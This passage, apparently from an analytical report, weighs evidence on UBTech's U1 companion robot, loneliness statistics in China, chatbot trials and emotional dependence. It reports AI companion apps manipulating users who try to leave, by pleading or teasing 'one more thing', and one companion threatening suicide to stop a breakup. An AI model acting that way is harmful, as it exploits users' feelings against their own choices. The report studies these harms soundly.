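The same article cites a Tencent survey in which 98 percent of respondents would consider AI companionship to make up for unmet social needs. That is weak evidence that they would pay 119,800 yuan for a robot, since AI companionship could mean an app that may cost nothing. The closest thing to a market price for a machine like the U1 comes from a JD.com auction in May, where another Chinese maker, 松延动力, sold a single lifelike robot named Xiaoyue for just over 110,000 yuan. At least one bidder was willing to pay nearly the price of a Lite, though the article doesn't identify the buyer or the purpose.

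### The Su Yan campaign

Wu Heng's Su Yan is a useful comparison because he aimed it at private individuals. According to 胡, its 129 Kickstarter backers pledged just over HK$1.26 million against a goal of HK$780,000. Wu also had about 400 early followers in private chat groups and planned to start deliveries in October.

The pledges average about HK$9,800 (US$1,250) per backer, far less than the robot's price of US$7,999. If all 129 backers had paid for one in full, the campaign would have raised about HK$8 million, but it raised only enough to buy roughly 20 robots. Most backers must therefore have made a part payment, received a steep discount or chosen a cheaper reward.

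Even so, the average pledge was nearly three times UBTech's deposit, and the backers knew the price. In those respects, 129 pledges are better evidence of demand than 129 reservations for the U1. But the pledges came from people outside China and were for a robot less than half the price of a Lite, so they can't be scaled up to predict how many Chinese customers would pay for a U1.

Wu's description of his backers is the most detailed profile of this kind of customer in the coverage, although it comes from the man selling the robot. They are typically 35 to 55, an age range largely between the young people and the elderly whom Zhou expects to be the U1's main users at home. The Hangzhou woman, who is 40, has more in common with Wu's backers than with the users Zhou expects.

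## Can an artificial companion make people less lonely?

The case for the U1 as a remedy for loneliness combines four claims: many people in China lack company, talking to the robot makes them feel heard, feeling heard makes them less lonely, and they have no better help available. Zhou Jian comes close to this argument when he names people who live alone as his customers and promises them a robot that will never call them annoying. Any one of these claims could be false even if the others are true. If a regular phone call from a volunteer works better, for instance, the robot may still help, but it becomes a poor use of 119,800 yuan.

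### How many people in China lack company?

Writers on the U1 usually start with households. 艾 (2026), in *优必选：一场关于“孤独与两性关系”的商业化实验*, cites the national statistical yearbook for the claim that 19.5 percent of households, more than 125 million, had only one member in 2024. Those figures imply a total of about 640 million households, but the official survey of November 2025, published in the National Bureau of Statistics of China's *Communiqué of the 1% National Population Sample Survey in 2025* (2026), gave a total of 514.65 million, according to gmt8press' *The National Bureau of Statistics released the main data* (2026). On that total, 125 million would be 24 percent, while 19.5 percent would be about 100 million.

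The 125 million figure probably comes from the 2020 census, which counted about that many one-person households, roughly a quarter of all family households. 艾 seems to have combined that census count with a percentage from a later survey. 谢 gives 127 million one-person households and 282 million single adults, and credits the statistics bureau's data for the first quarter of 2026. That source is odd because figures on household size normally come from censuses and annual surveys. The figures cited here don't support an estimate much more precise than 100 to 127 million one-person households.

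Marriage has become less common too. About 6.11 million couples registered a marriage in 2024, a fifth fewer than the year before, and 3.51 million couples divorced (Li, 2025, *China records 6.1m marriage registrations in 2024*). The number of people marrying for the first time fell from almost 12 million in 2023 to 9.17 million in 2024 (Chen, 2025, *China records 10-year low in first marriages*). The population is also ageing. About 320 million people, or 22.86 percent of the population, were 60 or older in 2025, and the average household had 2.52 members (Wang, 2026, *National statistics bureau releases population survey results*).

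None of these figures measures loneliness, since people can be lonely in a full household or live alone without being lonely. Neither 艾 nor 谢 cites a survey of loneliness in China. 艾's most striking figures on isolation are from Japan, where nearly 77,000 people who lived alone died at home in 2025. More than 22,000 of them were not found for over eight days.

Worldwide estimates of loneliness vary with the question asked. The University of British Columbia (UBC) cites surveys suggesting that about one person in four feels lonely, or some two billion people. Fortune (2026) cites Gallup for "more than a billion". China must have many lonely people on any such estimate. Even if only one in ten of those living alone there were lonely, that would be at least 10 million people, hundreds of times the number of U1 reservations. Anyone who presents the robot as an answer to a national problem needs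 a precise figure, though UBTech can find customers without one.

### What the loneliness scales measure

Most of the trials use some version of the UCLA Loneliness Scale, a questionnaire from the University of California, Los Angeles. The full version has 20 statements, such as "I am no longer close to anyone", and respondents mark how often they feel that way. A higher total means more loneliness. There are also eight-item and three-item versions, the shortest of which covers lacking companionship, feeling left out and feeling isolated. The scale measures loneliness much better than social isolation, because it doesn't count how many people a respondent has seen that week.

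The wording of the questions matters when trials disagree. Some researchers ask people how lonely they feel right now, while others ask how often they feel lonely in general. A man who has just enjoyed a chat can truthfully say that he isn't lonely now and also that he often feels close to nobody.

To compare trials that use different versions, researchers express results in standard deviations, a measure of how widely people's scores are spread. By convention, a difference of 0.2 standard deviations is small and 0.5 is medium.

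### Fifteen minutes with a chatbot

The supporters' best evidence is *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (De Freitas, Uguralp and colleagues, 2024). In April 2023 the researchers recruited people online and randomly assigned them to spend 15 minutes in one of several ways. Some talked to a chatbot called Jessie, which ran on a version of GPT-3. Others talked to another participant, watched YouTube or did nothing. Another group talked to Jessie after the researchers told them she was a person, and the analysis kept only those who believed it. Everyone rated their current loneliness from 0 to 100 before and after the 15 minutes.

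| Activity | People | Loneliness before | Loneliness after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot | 54 | 33.5 | 26.8 |
| Chatbot posing as a person | 32 | 42.7 | 32.8 |
| Another person | 46 | 38.4 | 31.3 |
| YouTube | 37 | 31.9 | 28.8 |
| Nothing | 58 | 41.2 | 46.1 |

The chatbot and the human stranger each lowered loneliness by about seven points, or a quarter of a standard deviation. De Freitas and colleagues concluded that an AI companion works as well as a person, but the groups were too small to establish that. The published statistics are consistent with a true difference of six or seven points in either direction, which is about as large as the effect itself. The stranger was also another paid participant typing into a chat window, which is a very limited form of human company.

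In a second, week-long experiment, 314 people completed daily 15-minute chats with a version of Jessie that ran on GPT-4 and remembered earlier conversations, while 362 others only rated their loneliness once a day. Over the week, the chatbot users' average loneliness score was 36.6 before a chat and 30.7 after it, a fall of 0.2 standard deviations. They were less lonely after chatting than the comparison group every day, but the difference was statistically significant on only four of the seven days.

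The relief didn't build up over the week, and most of it had gone by the next day's chat. Loneliness before the chats did fall over the week, but it also fell by about 1.4 points a day in the comparison group, which had no chatbot. The researchers suspect that being asked about their feelings every day felt to participants like a kind of care. *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* came out in the Journal of Consumer Research in 2026. Schoenberger quotes Hermann, an outside marketing professor, who fairly credited the paper with showing "momentary relief from loneliness".

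People in such experiments may guess what the researchers hope to find and answer accordingly. De Freitas and colleagues partly addressed this in a later study of 713 people by asking about loneliness only after the conversation. Those who had talked to the companion scored 25.6 for loneliness, against 36.9 for those who had used a chatbot limited to grammar, arithmetic and unit conversion. The effect therefore doesn't depend on first reminding people that they are lonely. But the limited chatbot refused to discuss most of what people might want to talk about, and comparing a companion with an irritating 15-minute conversation favours the companion.

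### Trials lasting two to four weeks

Longer trials have been much less encouraging. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) studied ChatGPT users for four weeks. Four of its authors worked at OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT. *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) describes a trial of the same length with British adults, in which the researchers made an AI model warmer or colder by adjusting its internal workings. *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (Guingrich and Graziano, 2025) tested Replika, a popular companion app. UBC's *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness* (2026) summarises a trial in which Ruo-Ning Li and other psychologists at the university compared a chatbot with a human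 pen-friend.

| Trial | People | Length and daily task | Compared with | Effect on loneliness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fang and colleagues | 981 | 4 weeks, at least 5 minutes with ChatGPT | other versions of ChatGPT | very small fall overall |
| Kirk and colleagues | 2,028 | 4 weeks, 5–10 minutes each weekday | a colder version of the same AI | no clear difference |
| Guingrich and Graziano | 183 | 3 weeks, at least 10 minutes with Replika | word games | no clear difference |
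| UBC | 296 | 2 weeks, texting a supportive chatbot | texting a student, or a one-sentence diary | no better than the diary |

The fall in loneliness that Fang and colleagues measured is weak evidence that chatbots help, because everyone in the trial used one. They note that holidays or the season could explain it. Their comparisons between groups are more reliable, though all the differences were tiny. People who spoke with ChatGPT aloud ended up less lonely than those who typed, which is mildly encouraging for a talking robot, but the advantage disappeared among those who used it longest each day. People told to discuss personal matters ended up lonelier than those who could talk about anything.

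Kirk and colleagues had enough participants to detect a modest benefit. They combined an eight-item loneliness scale with questions about contact with family and friends into one measure of social health. After a month, users of the warmer AI scored 0.04 standard deviations better on this measure than users of the colder one, with a margin of error from slightly worse to 0.10 better. People felt happier just after talking to the warmer AI, but this effect shrank over the weeks. Both groups used an AI, so the trial tested the effect of warmth and couldn't show whether having a chatbot helps at all.

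The same trial also tested memory of past conversations, one of UBTech's selling points for the U1. Kirk and colleagues gave some participants an AI that could draw on their earlier chats and others an AI that couldn't. The first group rated the AI's memory at 84 out of 100 and the second group rated it at 33, but the memory made no detectable difference to participants' social or emotional health.

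Guingrich and Graziano's comparison of Replika with word games comes closer to what a buyer would want to know, but only 155 people finished. A trial with fewer than 80 people in each group can easily miss an effect as small as the one De Freitas and colleagues found. Replika users did express a stronger wish for company and support than those playing word games after one week and again after two, but the difference had gone by the end of the third week.

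Li's team ran the most direct test of the supporters' claim. One group of students chatted with Sam, a chatbot that listened, validated their feelings and checked in on them, while students in another group each texted a randomly chosen fellow student. Only the students with human partners became less lonely, by around nine percent according to 404 Media's *Texting a Random Stranger Better for Loneliness Than Talking to a Chatbot*. Sam improved students' moods, and the researchers stress that they found no sign of harm.

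The comparison wasn't perfectly even. The human pairs had met briefly in the laboratory before texting, and most students weren't very lonely to begin with, as Petrova (2026) explains in *Texting a stranger works better to fight loneliness*. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026), a review of this research, adds that it is unclear whether Sam remembered earlier conversations. Given Kirk and colleagues' results on memory, I expect Sam's memory mattered less than the pairs' earlier meeting.

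In *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) paid 625 American ChatGPT users to give up AI assistants, some for two weeks and the rest for a single day. Loneliness fell by 0.10 standard deviations more in the two-week group, which also socialized more. Two weeks after the experiment ended, the gap was 0.16 standard deviations, although only 442 people were still responding. About 84 percent of participants had used ChatGPT mostly for productivity, so the trial provides little evidence about companions, but it is evidence against the simple belief that talking more with machines makes people less lonely.

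### Is it enough to feel heard?

De Freitas and colleagues also tried to find out why Jessie helped. They gave 1,381 people one of three chatbots for 15 minutes: the caring companion, a formal assistant that offered no emotional response, or the limited one that handled only grammar, arithmetic and units. Loneliness fell by 8.7 points with the companion and 2.1 with the assistant, and did not fall with the limited chatbot. Participants also rated how heard they felt, using statements such as "The chatbot put itself in my shoes". The companion scored 71 out of 100, the assistant 25 and the limited chatbot 12.

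In a statistical analysis, feeling heard accounted for most of the companion's advantage, and how competently it kept up the conversation accounted for a smaller part. People clearly can feel heard by software, as supporters claim, but the evidence that this makes them less lonely is weaker. Participants rated feeling heard and loneliness in the same sitting, so a good mood could have improved both answers. The chatbots also differed in more than empathy. Jessie had a name and appeared to type, whereas the assistant asked people to wait while it processed their request.

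The UBC trial casts doubt on the idea that feeling heard is enough to reduce loneliness. Sam expressed more empathy than the human partners did, but only the human partners reduced loneliness. Li thinks people may also need the chance to give something back. Students responded with much less empathy to Sam than to a fellow student, presumably because Sam had no troubles of its own. If Li is right, the companion Zhou promises may fail to relieve loneliness because it is never annoyed and wants nothing.

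In a related objection, the behavioural scientist Nicholas Epley argues in Fortune that talking to a chatbot creates no meaningful connection because it doesn't give people the sense that another person knows them. Someone can be heard in fifteen minutes, but being known takes a person who will still remember and care next month. This could explain why the short experiments show much better results than the long ones, but so could the different ways they ask about loneliness. No trial has yet separated the two explanations by asking the same people both questions over several months.

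### From chat windows to robots

The research so far concerns text or voice on a screen. Studies of physical robots have mostly involved older people and small animal-like machines. De Freitas and colleagues reviewed these studies and report that meta-analyses, which pool the results of many trials, found no significant effect of robot pets on loneliness, while some other studies with older adults were more promising. In one of the promising studies, Banks and colleagues (2008) had nursing-home residents spend time each week with either a living dog or Sony's robot dog Aibo. Both groups became less lonely than residents who had neither.

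These results don't apply well to a healthy 40-year-old with a U1 at home. Nursing-home residents may have few visitors and little to do, so almost any regular event could help. Staff also often bring the robot in and talk to residents about it, so some of the benefit may come from the staff. And robot pets don't hold conversations, which are the main thing the U1 offers.

The chatbot trials match the U1's conversation better, but their participants were paid to take part and hadn't chosen a companion. People who spend 119,800 yuan on a U1 may benefit more, or they may be lonelier in ways a robot can't relieve. None of the trials took place in China. 艾 cites a 2025 survey by the China Youth and Children Research Center in which nearly half of students said they turned to AI with their troubles, but that figure doesn't show whether it helps.

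The U1's battery lasts two to four hours, easily enough for the 5 to 20 minutes a day that study participants usually talked. The pauses of several seconds that reporters noticed are more worrying, because De Freitas and colleagues found that a chatbot's competence in conversation, which includes replying promptly, helped relieve loneliness.

None of these trials used a life-size humanoid. UBTech says it began shipping the U1 in September 2026, so no trial lasting several months with ordinary owners could have finished by early December. The company could run one with the 100 robots it promised to donate, which 艾 says are meant for groups that include old people living without their children and parents who have lost an only child. If UBTech chose the recipients at random from a list of 200 and measured everyone's loneliness for six months, it could reliably detect an effect of about 0.4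 standard deviations. But the donated robots are to be replicas of dead relatives, so the result would be harder to apply to an ordinary U1.

### Why surveys of users can't settle the question

People who use AI companions may well be lonelier than people who don't. De Freitas and colleagues describe a survey by Maples and colleagues (2024) of students who used Replika. The students were lonelier than average but felt that the app gave them a lot of social support.

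The survey is consistent both with companions making people lonely, as critics could argue, and with lonely people looking for help, as supporters could argue. Suppose companion users start at 50 on a 100-point loneliness scale, everyone else is at 35, and the companion lowers each user's loneliness by 5 points. A survey would then find the users at 45, still 10 points lonelier than everyone else, even though the companion had helped them. A third factor could also cause both loneliness and companion use. For example, a teenager whose family has just moved to another city may be lonely and have more time for chatbots because of the move.

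Studies of longer use also leave the cause unclear. In *Living with AI Companions* (2026), sustained use of a companion predicted lower well-being, through less contact with people. But someone going through a divorce might keep using a companion, see fewer people and feel worse, all because of the divorce. Fang and colleagues found that people who spent more time with ChatGPT each day ended the month lonelier. This doesn't establish that the extra time made them lonelier, because participants chose how long to talk, even though the researchers assigned the type of chatbot at random.

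### What human help achieves

Programmes that rely on people have a longer record, with modest results. In a 2011 meta-analysis of randomised trials, Masi and colleagues found that such programmes reduced loneliness by about 0.2 standard deviations on average. The few that trained people to question habits of thought, such as expecting others to reject them, reduced it by about 0.6. The average effect is no larger than the one De Freitas and colleagues measured after a chat with Jessie. But they measured loneliness within minutes of a conversation, while these programmes aim to reduce it in ordinary life.

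Human help can be as simple as a short phone call. De Freitas and colleagues describe a four-week programme by Kahlon and colleagues (2021) in which trained callers telephoned people two to five times a week for about ten minutes, and loneliness fell. In the UBC trial, students in the human-help group communicated by phone with another first-year student. A third of them exchanged contact details at the end, so some may have made a friend as well as lowering their loneliness score.

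Calls are also cheap compared with a robot. Five ten-minute calls a week come to about 43 hours a year. If a caller earned 50 yuan an hour, the price of a U1 Lite would pay for one person's calls for about 55 years, or half as long if training and administration doubled the cost.

The usual reply is that human help can't reach everybody. De Freitas and colleagues make this argument for AI companions, especially for people in remote places or with limited mobility. It is a good argument for software, which can serve another user at little cost, but not yet for the U1, because analysts expected UBTech to deliver at most 2,000 robots in 2026. By comparison, one full-time caller could ring nearly 50 people five times a week, so about 21,000 callers could reach a million people.

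Some people will surely not find a caller, and others would rather not talk to a stranger. Elizabeth Dunn, the UBC study's senior author, thinks AI companions could be valuable for more isolated people, such as the elderly, who have fewer chances than students to meet anyone. However, many companion apps offer basic conversation for free, and the relief in the experiments came from conversation on a screen. To justify the U1's price as a treatment for loneliness, UBTech would have to compare the robot with the same software on a phone and show that the body adds something.

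## Can people become emotionally dependent on one?

A companion can be hard to give up even if it does little for someone's loneliness. To an observer, emotional dependence looks much like attachment, which is affection for a particular companion and a wish to return to it, or heavy use, which is spending a lot of time with one. Neither amounts to dependence unless the user can't easily cut down and other parts of life suffer. *Companionship-oriented conversational AI use and loneliness among community-dwelling older adults* notes that among people who use a companion for similar amounts of time, some may enjoy it casually while others may have come to rely on it as a central way to manage their feelings.

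An imaginary owner, a retired teacher in Changsha called Mrs Lin, talks to her U1 for two hours after dinner on Monday and again on Tuesday. On Wednesday her choir meets, and she gets home too late to talk. On Thursday the robot won't start. She is sorry, because she had been looking forward to telling it about the choir, but she rings her sister instead and sleeps well. A technician repairs it on Saturday morning, and she talks to it for three hours that day and three on Sunday. Mrs Lin is attached to the robot, which she has named and would hate to lose, and she uses it heavily, for ten hours that week. But she managed three days without it, and her sleep, her singing and her relationship with her sister didn't suffer.

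A woman would be dependent on the robot if she had skipped choir to stay with it, lain awake one night, and already tried and failed to use it less. A man who talks to a companion for only 15 minutes each morning could also be dependent if he can't face work without it.

### How researchers measure dependence

Most researchers measure emotional dependence with questionnaires adapted from older ones about addiction or unhealthy attachment to people. Fang and colleagues used two in their four-week ChatGPT trial. A companion report, *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (2025), identifies them as the ADS-9, for emotional dependence, and the Problematic ChatGPT Use Scale. The first covers distress at separation and feeling a need for the chatbot, and the second covers signs such as preoccupation, lost sleep and hiding one's use from others.

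In *When loneliness amplifies the risk of problematic emotional dependence*, Liu, Shih and colleagues (2026) wrote a six-item scale for companion users in China. Three items are about losing control: failed attempts to cut down, irritability or anxiety without the companion, and continued use despite knowing it does harm. The other three are about closeness, and include feeling that the companion "really understands me as a person", which Mrs Lin could feel without being dependent.

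The researchers checked whether the two halves of the scale, closeness and loss of control, measured different things, and found an almost perfect correlation between them (0.9998, after allowing for measurement error). The two may really go together that tightly, or respondents may have given much the same answer to every question. Either way, the scale can't distinguish an attached user from a dependent one. *How AI Companionship Develops* (2025) separates the two more, with different questions on whether the companion is irreplaceable, whether the user feels a growing urge to use it, and whether a ban would make the user restless.

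*A scoping review on the mental health harms of LLM-based chatbots* warns that some scales may also fail to distinguish emotional dependence from practical reliance. A programmer may feel anxious when ChatGPT is down because she has a deadline. In *Always Want to Use it for Everything* (2026), dependent young adults were more eager than others to use chatbots in their jobs, which suggests that such scales partly measure practical reliance.

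### What could make the U1 hard to give up?

A companion app can answer at three in the morning or on the bus, when a friend may be asleep or at work, so its user never has to practise coping alone. This applies less to the U1 than to almost any app. Its battery soon runs down and the cheaper versions can't walk, so nobody can take one to the office or turn to it after a quarrel in a restaurant. These limits protect users only partly, since one charge lasts through Mrs Lin's evenings with the robot. The protection would largely disappear if the robot could talk while plugged in, or if UBTech put the same character on a phone.

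Memory could make a companion hard to replace. After three years, a U1 would hold a record of its owner's illnesses, jokes and family quarrels that a rival's robot would lack. UBTech promises that users can export their data, but this would help them switch only if another maker's software could use the file. The experimental evidence is weak so far. Kirk and colleagues found that people rated an AI with memory about 3 points more like a friend on a 100-point scale, but memory did not change how engaging or likeable they found it. The trial lasted only four weeks, so it offers little evidence about the effect of a history built up over three years.

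A companion that agrees with whatever its user says may also make other company feel like hard work. Xu Jianhui thought such companions easily lead users to rely on them too much. For *Breaking Up is Hard to Do*, Chen and Hiniker (2026) interviewed 16 young adults who had been in romantic relationships with AI companions, 13 of whom also shared parts of their chats. The companions adapted closely to the user's point of view. This mechanism applies to the U1, given the unfailing patience Zhou Jian promises.

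Too much warmth may weaken the bond, however. Kirk and colleagues tested several levels of warmth, and people became most attached to a moderately warm AI. The warmest version put some of them off. Warmth isn't the same as agreement, but the result suggests that people could tire of an endlessly devoted robot before they came to depend on it.

### A seller who earns from continued use

Companion apps make money from subscriptions, advertising and extras, so they earn less when users leave early. In *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025) examined what six popular apps do when a user says goodbye. In 200 conversations on each app, GPT-4o played the user, exchanged four messages with a companion and then said it was leaving. PolyBuzz's companions tried to keep the user from leaving in 59 percent of farewells, Talkie's in 57, Replika's in 31,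 Character.AI's in 26.5 and Chai's in 13.5. The average for these five was 37.4 percent. Flourish, a wellness app that operates as a public benefit corporation, did so in none of its conversations.

The contrast with Flourish suggests that a company's purpose matters, although one app is weak evidence. How an app makes money doesn't explain the rest of the ranking well, since Chai shows ads and still had the lowest rate of the five.

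The researchers then tested whether such messages work. They asked 1,161 American adults to chat with a companion for 15 minutes and say goodbye. On average, people who got a polite farewell stayed another 16 seconds, those whose companion begged them not to go stayed 42, and those whose companion said it had one more thing to tell them stayed 98. Curiosity and anger, but not enjoyment, explained the extra messages. The researchers read 250 of the conversations that had continued, and in three-quarters of them the person had repeated that they wanted to leave.

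The paper reports an increase in engagement of "up to 14×", but this amounts to a minute and a half as users are leaving, which is too little to suggest addiction. Pleading with users to stay could even drive them away. In a later experiment, needy and coercive messages did the most to make people want to quit the app.

Users in long relationships may find such messages harder to dismiss. Chen and Hiniker's participants described companions that claimed to need their care and coaxed them to keep talking. One companion threatened suicide when the user suggested ending the relationship. The researchers recruited some participants from among people who had posted about their experiences, so the study can't show how common such messages are.

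UBTech has less incentive than an app company to encourage dependence at first, because it receives the full price before the robot's first conversation at home. But Zhou also hopes to earn money from services after the sale. *优必选周剑：超仿生机器人订单破万，最低11.98万起* (2026), a column on DoNews, interpreted his launch remarks to mean that UBTech wants to sell continued company, continued upgrades and continued charges. If owners pay by the month, the company will lose money whenever one loses interest. Since the U1 needs no wake word, its software could call out to an owner who was leaving the room. There is no evidence that it does, and the Interim Measures restrict such tactics.

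### Does more use lead to more dependence?

Three research teams have randomly assigned people to different kinds of chatbot use and then tracked them. *Early Signals of Problematic AI Use* (Suh, Hadley and Saha, 2026) followed up with participants in a five-week experiment a year after it ended.

| Study | Amount of use | Comparison | Result for dependence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fang and colleagues | about 5 minutes a day for 4 weeks | people who chose to use ChatGPT less | higher among those who used it longer |
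| Kirk and colleagues | 5–10 minutes each weekday for 4 weeks | a colder AI | one extra person with a warning pattern per 23 |
| Suh and colleagues | at least 10 minutes a day for 5 weeks | people who used AI as usual | no clear difference a year later |

In Fang and colleagues' trial, people who spent more time with ChatGPT each day ended the month more emotionally dependent on it, even after the researchers allowed for how dependent they had been at the start. But as with the trial's finding on time and loneliness, the cause could run the other way, because people who are becoming dependent will choose to talk for longer. Dependence was also low, averaging 1.45 on a five-point scale after the first week. Even the heaviest user averaged less than 28 minutes a day, about a third of what Mrs Lin spends, so the trial can't show what happens to people who talk for hours.

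The comparisons that Fang and colleagues randomised are mildly reassuring about a robot that talks. People who spoke with ChatGPT became slightly less dependent than people who typed, though this advantage faded with longer daily use. People assigned personal topics also became slightly less dependent than those who chose their own.

Kirk and colleagues seem to contradict this last finding, but they measured something different. In their trial, people who discussed emotional matters scored 8.6 points higher on reliance, out of 100, than those who discussed politics. They counted wanting to talk problems over with the AI between sessions and acting on its advice as reliance, and a person can do both without being dependent.

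Their more worrying result was that some participants came to want the AI more while liking it less. The researchers classed these participants, 23 percent of the total, as showing signs of dependency. The warm AI began with an 11-point lead over the cold one in how engaging people found it, but the lead had shrunk to 4 points by the twentieth session. Over the same weeks, people grew sadder when their conversations ended, and more so with the warm AI.

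The 23 percent of participants whose wanting rose while their liking fell were not necessarily dependent. Wanting rose in about 68 percent of participants and liking fell in about 41 percent, so about 28 percent would have shown both by chance if the two trends were unrelated. The difference between the randomised groups is better evidence. One more person showed the pattern for every 23 who used the warm AI instead of the cold one, or for every 11 when the conversations were also emotional. A U1 owner would typically have both warmth and emotional conversation.

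The longest follow-up is by Suh and colleagues. In 2024 the original researchers had asked some participants to discuss personal and emotional matters with an AI every day, while others carried on as usual. A year after the experiment, the 69 people from the first group were no more dependent than the 45 from the second, though so small a study could have missed a difference. Only 7 of the 114 scored above the midpoint for problematic use. The 35 people who didn't return had been more impulsive and more likely to report a mental-health condition, so the study may have lost some of those most at risk.

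Many users also stop. *Living with AI Companions* surveyed Character.AI users twice, about a year apart, and 108 of the 439 who answered the second survey no longer used chatbots at all. The researchers lost touch with 743 others. *My Boyfriend is AI* (2025) analysed 1,506 posts from a Reddit community for people with AI partners, which attracts enthusiasts. Dependence or addiction came up in 9.5 percent of the posts, while 71 percent mentioned no harm. These percentages count posts, not people, and someone who is deeply dependent may not describe themselves that way.

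### Who is most at risk?

The evidence is mixed on whether lonely people are more likely to become dependent. Liu and colleagues surveyed 666 adult users in China between February and April 2026, recruiting them from AI companion communities on Weibo and Xiaohongshu. Lonelier users scored somewhat higher for dependence (a correlation of 0.19), but the link disappeared once the researchers accounted for how human the companion seemed and how well it met the user's needs. In Suh and colleagues' study, loneliness at the start didn't predict problematic use a year later.

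People's reasons for using AI were more informative. Participants who had said they used it for company or to escape from problems scored about half a point higher on a five-point scale of problematic use a year later. Those who used AI to manage their feelings also scored higher, and this motive was more strongly linked to their scores than how often they used AI. Part of that link exists because the scale includes questions about turning to AI to relieve anxiety or helplessness.

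Older adults were more dependent in Fang and colleagues' trial and reported more problematic use in Suh and colleagues' study. Both studies used American or mostly American-style online panels of adults, but the findings may still matter for the U1 because Zhou names the elderly as one of its two main groups of users. Fang and colleagues also found more dependence among people who had used companion apps before, and among those whose chatbot had a voice of the opposite sex. The finding about voices may also be relevant to the U1, since buyers choose their robot's sex, and it deserves more weight than most exploratory findings because the researchers assigned the voices at random.

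In Liu and colleagues' survey, users who found their companion more human-like also tended to be more dependent on it, with a correlation of 0.56. The questions on human-likeness and on dependence both asked whether the companion understands the user, which probably inflates the correlation. Because the survey was conducted only once, it can't rule out that dependence led users to see their companions as more human. Fewer than 13 percent of respondents used a companion every day, even though the researchers had recruited in communities devoted to companions.

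People already in distress may feel worse after talking to a companion. *Beyond Her* (2026) found that nearly 44 percent of vulnerable users of role-play companions had lower and less stable moods during and after use. Mildly distressed users felt better, mostly on the same day, but then got worse. This pattern resembles withdrawal, but people may also turn to a companion during a bad week that would have continued anyway.

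### Losing the companion

Mrs Lin isn't dependent on her robot, but she would grieve if UBTech switched it off for good. Loss is therefore a separate harm from dependence, and it can affect any attached user. A company can cause it without closing, since *"Death" of a Chatbot* (2026) lists model changes and erased data alongside shutdowns. The paper explains that the grief is often ambiguous because the companion may still be there in some form, which leaves no clear moment to mourn.

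The best-known case is Replika, which removed erotic role-play in 2023. *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (2026) cites research in which users treated the change as their companion's death. The paper studies the protests over OpenAI's removal of GPT-4o from ChatGPT, a general-purpose service, so the problem extends beyond companion apps. A Reddit user in *My Boyfriend is AI* said of a similar loss, "I felt like a good friend had died". Small changes can also upset users. One participant in *From Reliance to Overreliance* (2026) complained that the companion had stopped sending messages, gifts, flowers and poems.

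Users have little control over such an ending, as the sale of Character.AI, one of the largest companion services, shows. Its parent company filed for bankruptcy in Delaware on 12 October 2026, according to its *Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice* (2026). On 2 December it announced in *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026) that Smirks and Pangs Acquisition had won the platform with a bid of over $32 million. Users are to keep their accounts, characters and chat histories, but the buyer won't receive the accounts of under-18s, who will presumably lose theirs. The sale still needs court approval, and a hearing is scheduled for 7 and 8 December.

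Most adult users may therefore keep their companions, but the new owner will have records of their conversations. Harrison Dupré (2026), in *Bankrupt Chatbot Startup Looking to Sell Troves of Child Data*, reports that 42 state attorneys general tried to block the sale. They said the data included the chat histories of more than 21 million American accounts.

If the U1's services ended, its owner would still have the robot's body. Its memories might survive too, since tech360.tv describes encrypted storage on the robot itself. But its more thoughtful replies probably depend on remote servers, and without them it probably could not hold a good conversation. Repairs to the skin and motors would require parts that few other companies make. The owner could be left with a robot that looks familiar but gives duller answers, which is close to the ambiguous loss that app users describe.

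UBTech speaks of emotional support "throughout different stages of life", yet it lost 789 million yuan in 2025, according to the DoNews column. *Harmful Traits of AI Companions* (2025) notes that few norms or requirements oblige companies to plan for the end of a companion. UBTech could reduce the risk of owners losing theirs by guaranteeing a minimum number of years of service and a final software version that works offline.

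### Is dependence always bad?

Defenders of companion robots can reply that people also depend on pets, partners and medicines. This is a good answer to anyone who treats reliance itself as a disorder. A diabetic can't cut down on insulin, but insulin lets her work and see her friends. If a robot helped a nervous widower do the same, his reliance wouldn't count as emotional dependence in the sense used here, because it would improve the rest of his life. Grief at losing the robot wouldn't mean the attachment was a mistake, any more than grief for a dog does.

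The comparison with partners, dogs and medicines is weaker on the question of control. A companion robot's maker could change its character overnight, which no company can do to a dog. Doctors prescribe medicines after trials, at known doses, and can help patients come off them gradually. Nobody has established how much use of a companion robot is safe, and its maker may earn more when the owner uses it more. Partners and dogs also make demands, and a dog gets its owner out of the house.

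The other reply is that dependence may be better than having nobody. This is persuasive for a housebound person with no family and little chance of meeting anyone. They have few activities for the robot to replace, and several years of company may be worth having even if they later lose it. But the argument requires the robot to actually help, and the longer trials found little lasting relief from loneliness.

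It also applies to fewer users than its supporters imply. Only 77 of the 666 Chinese users in Liu and colleagues' survey, fewer than one in eight, had no face-to-face contact with family or friends in a typical week. The others had somebody, however unsatisfactory, and would be worse off if dependence made them lose those people.

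## Would companion robots weaken relationships between people?

An owner could lose touch with people without becoming dependent on the robot. Mrs Lin can manage three days without her U1, but if she got used to telling it her news every evening, she might start ringing her sister once a fortnight instead of once a week. Critics of the U1 give two reasons to expect contact to decline like this. The displacement argument is that time spent with the robot replaces time spent with people. The lost-tolerance argument is that someone used to a partner who is always patient will put up with less from a human one.

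Guo Baozhe's commentary in the Beijing News on 5 July makes both arguments. Guo recalls a comic sketch about a grandmother who combs her robot's hair, tells it stories about the past and lays a place for it at dinner. Her three children live in other cities, and their video calls feel like progress reports at work. Guo says primary-school teachers have noticed pupils who would rather tell their secrets to software, because it won't laugh at them or tell their parents. Some old people, too, find software more agreeable to talk to than their own children. Guo argues that family ties weaken once these conversations take time from those within the family. On tolerance, Guo compares perfect company to a camera with a beauty filter, and says people who get used to it form a false idea of real relationships, in which a parent's nagging, for instance, expresses concern.

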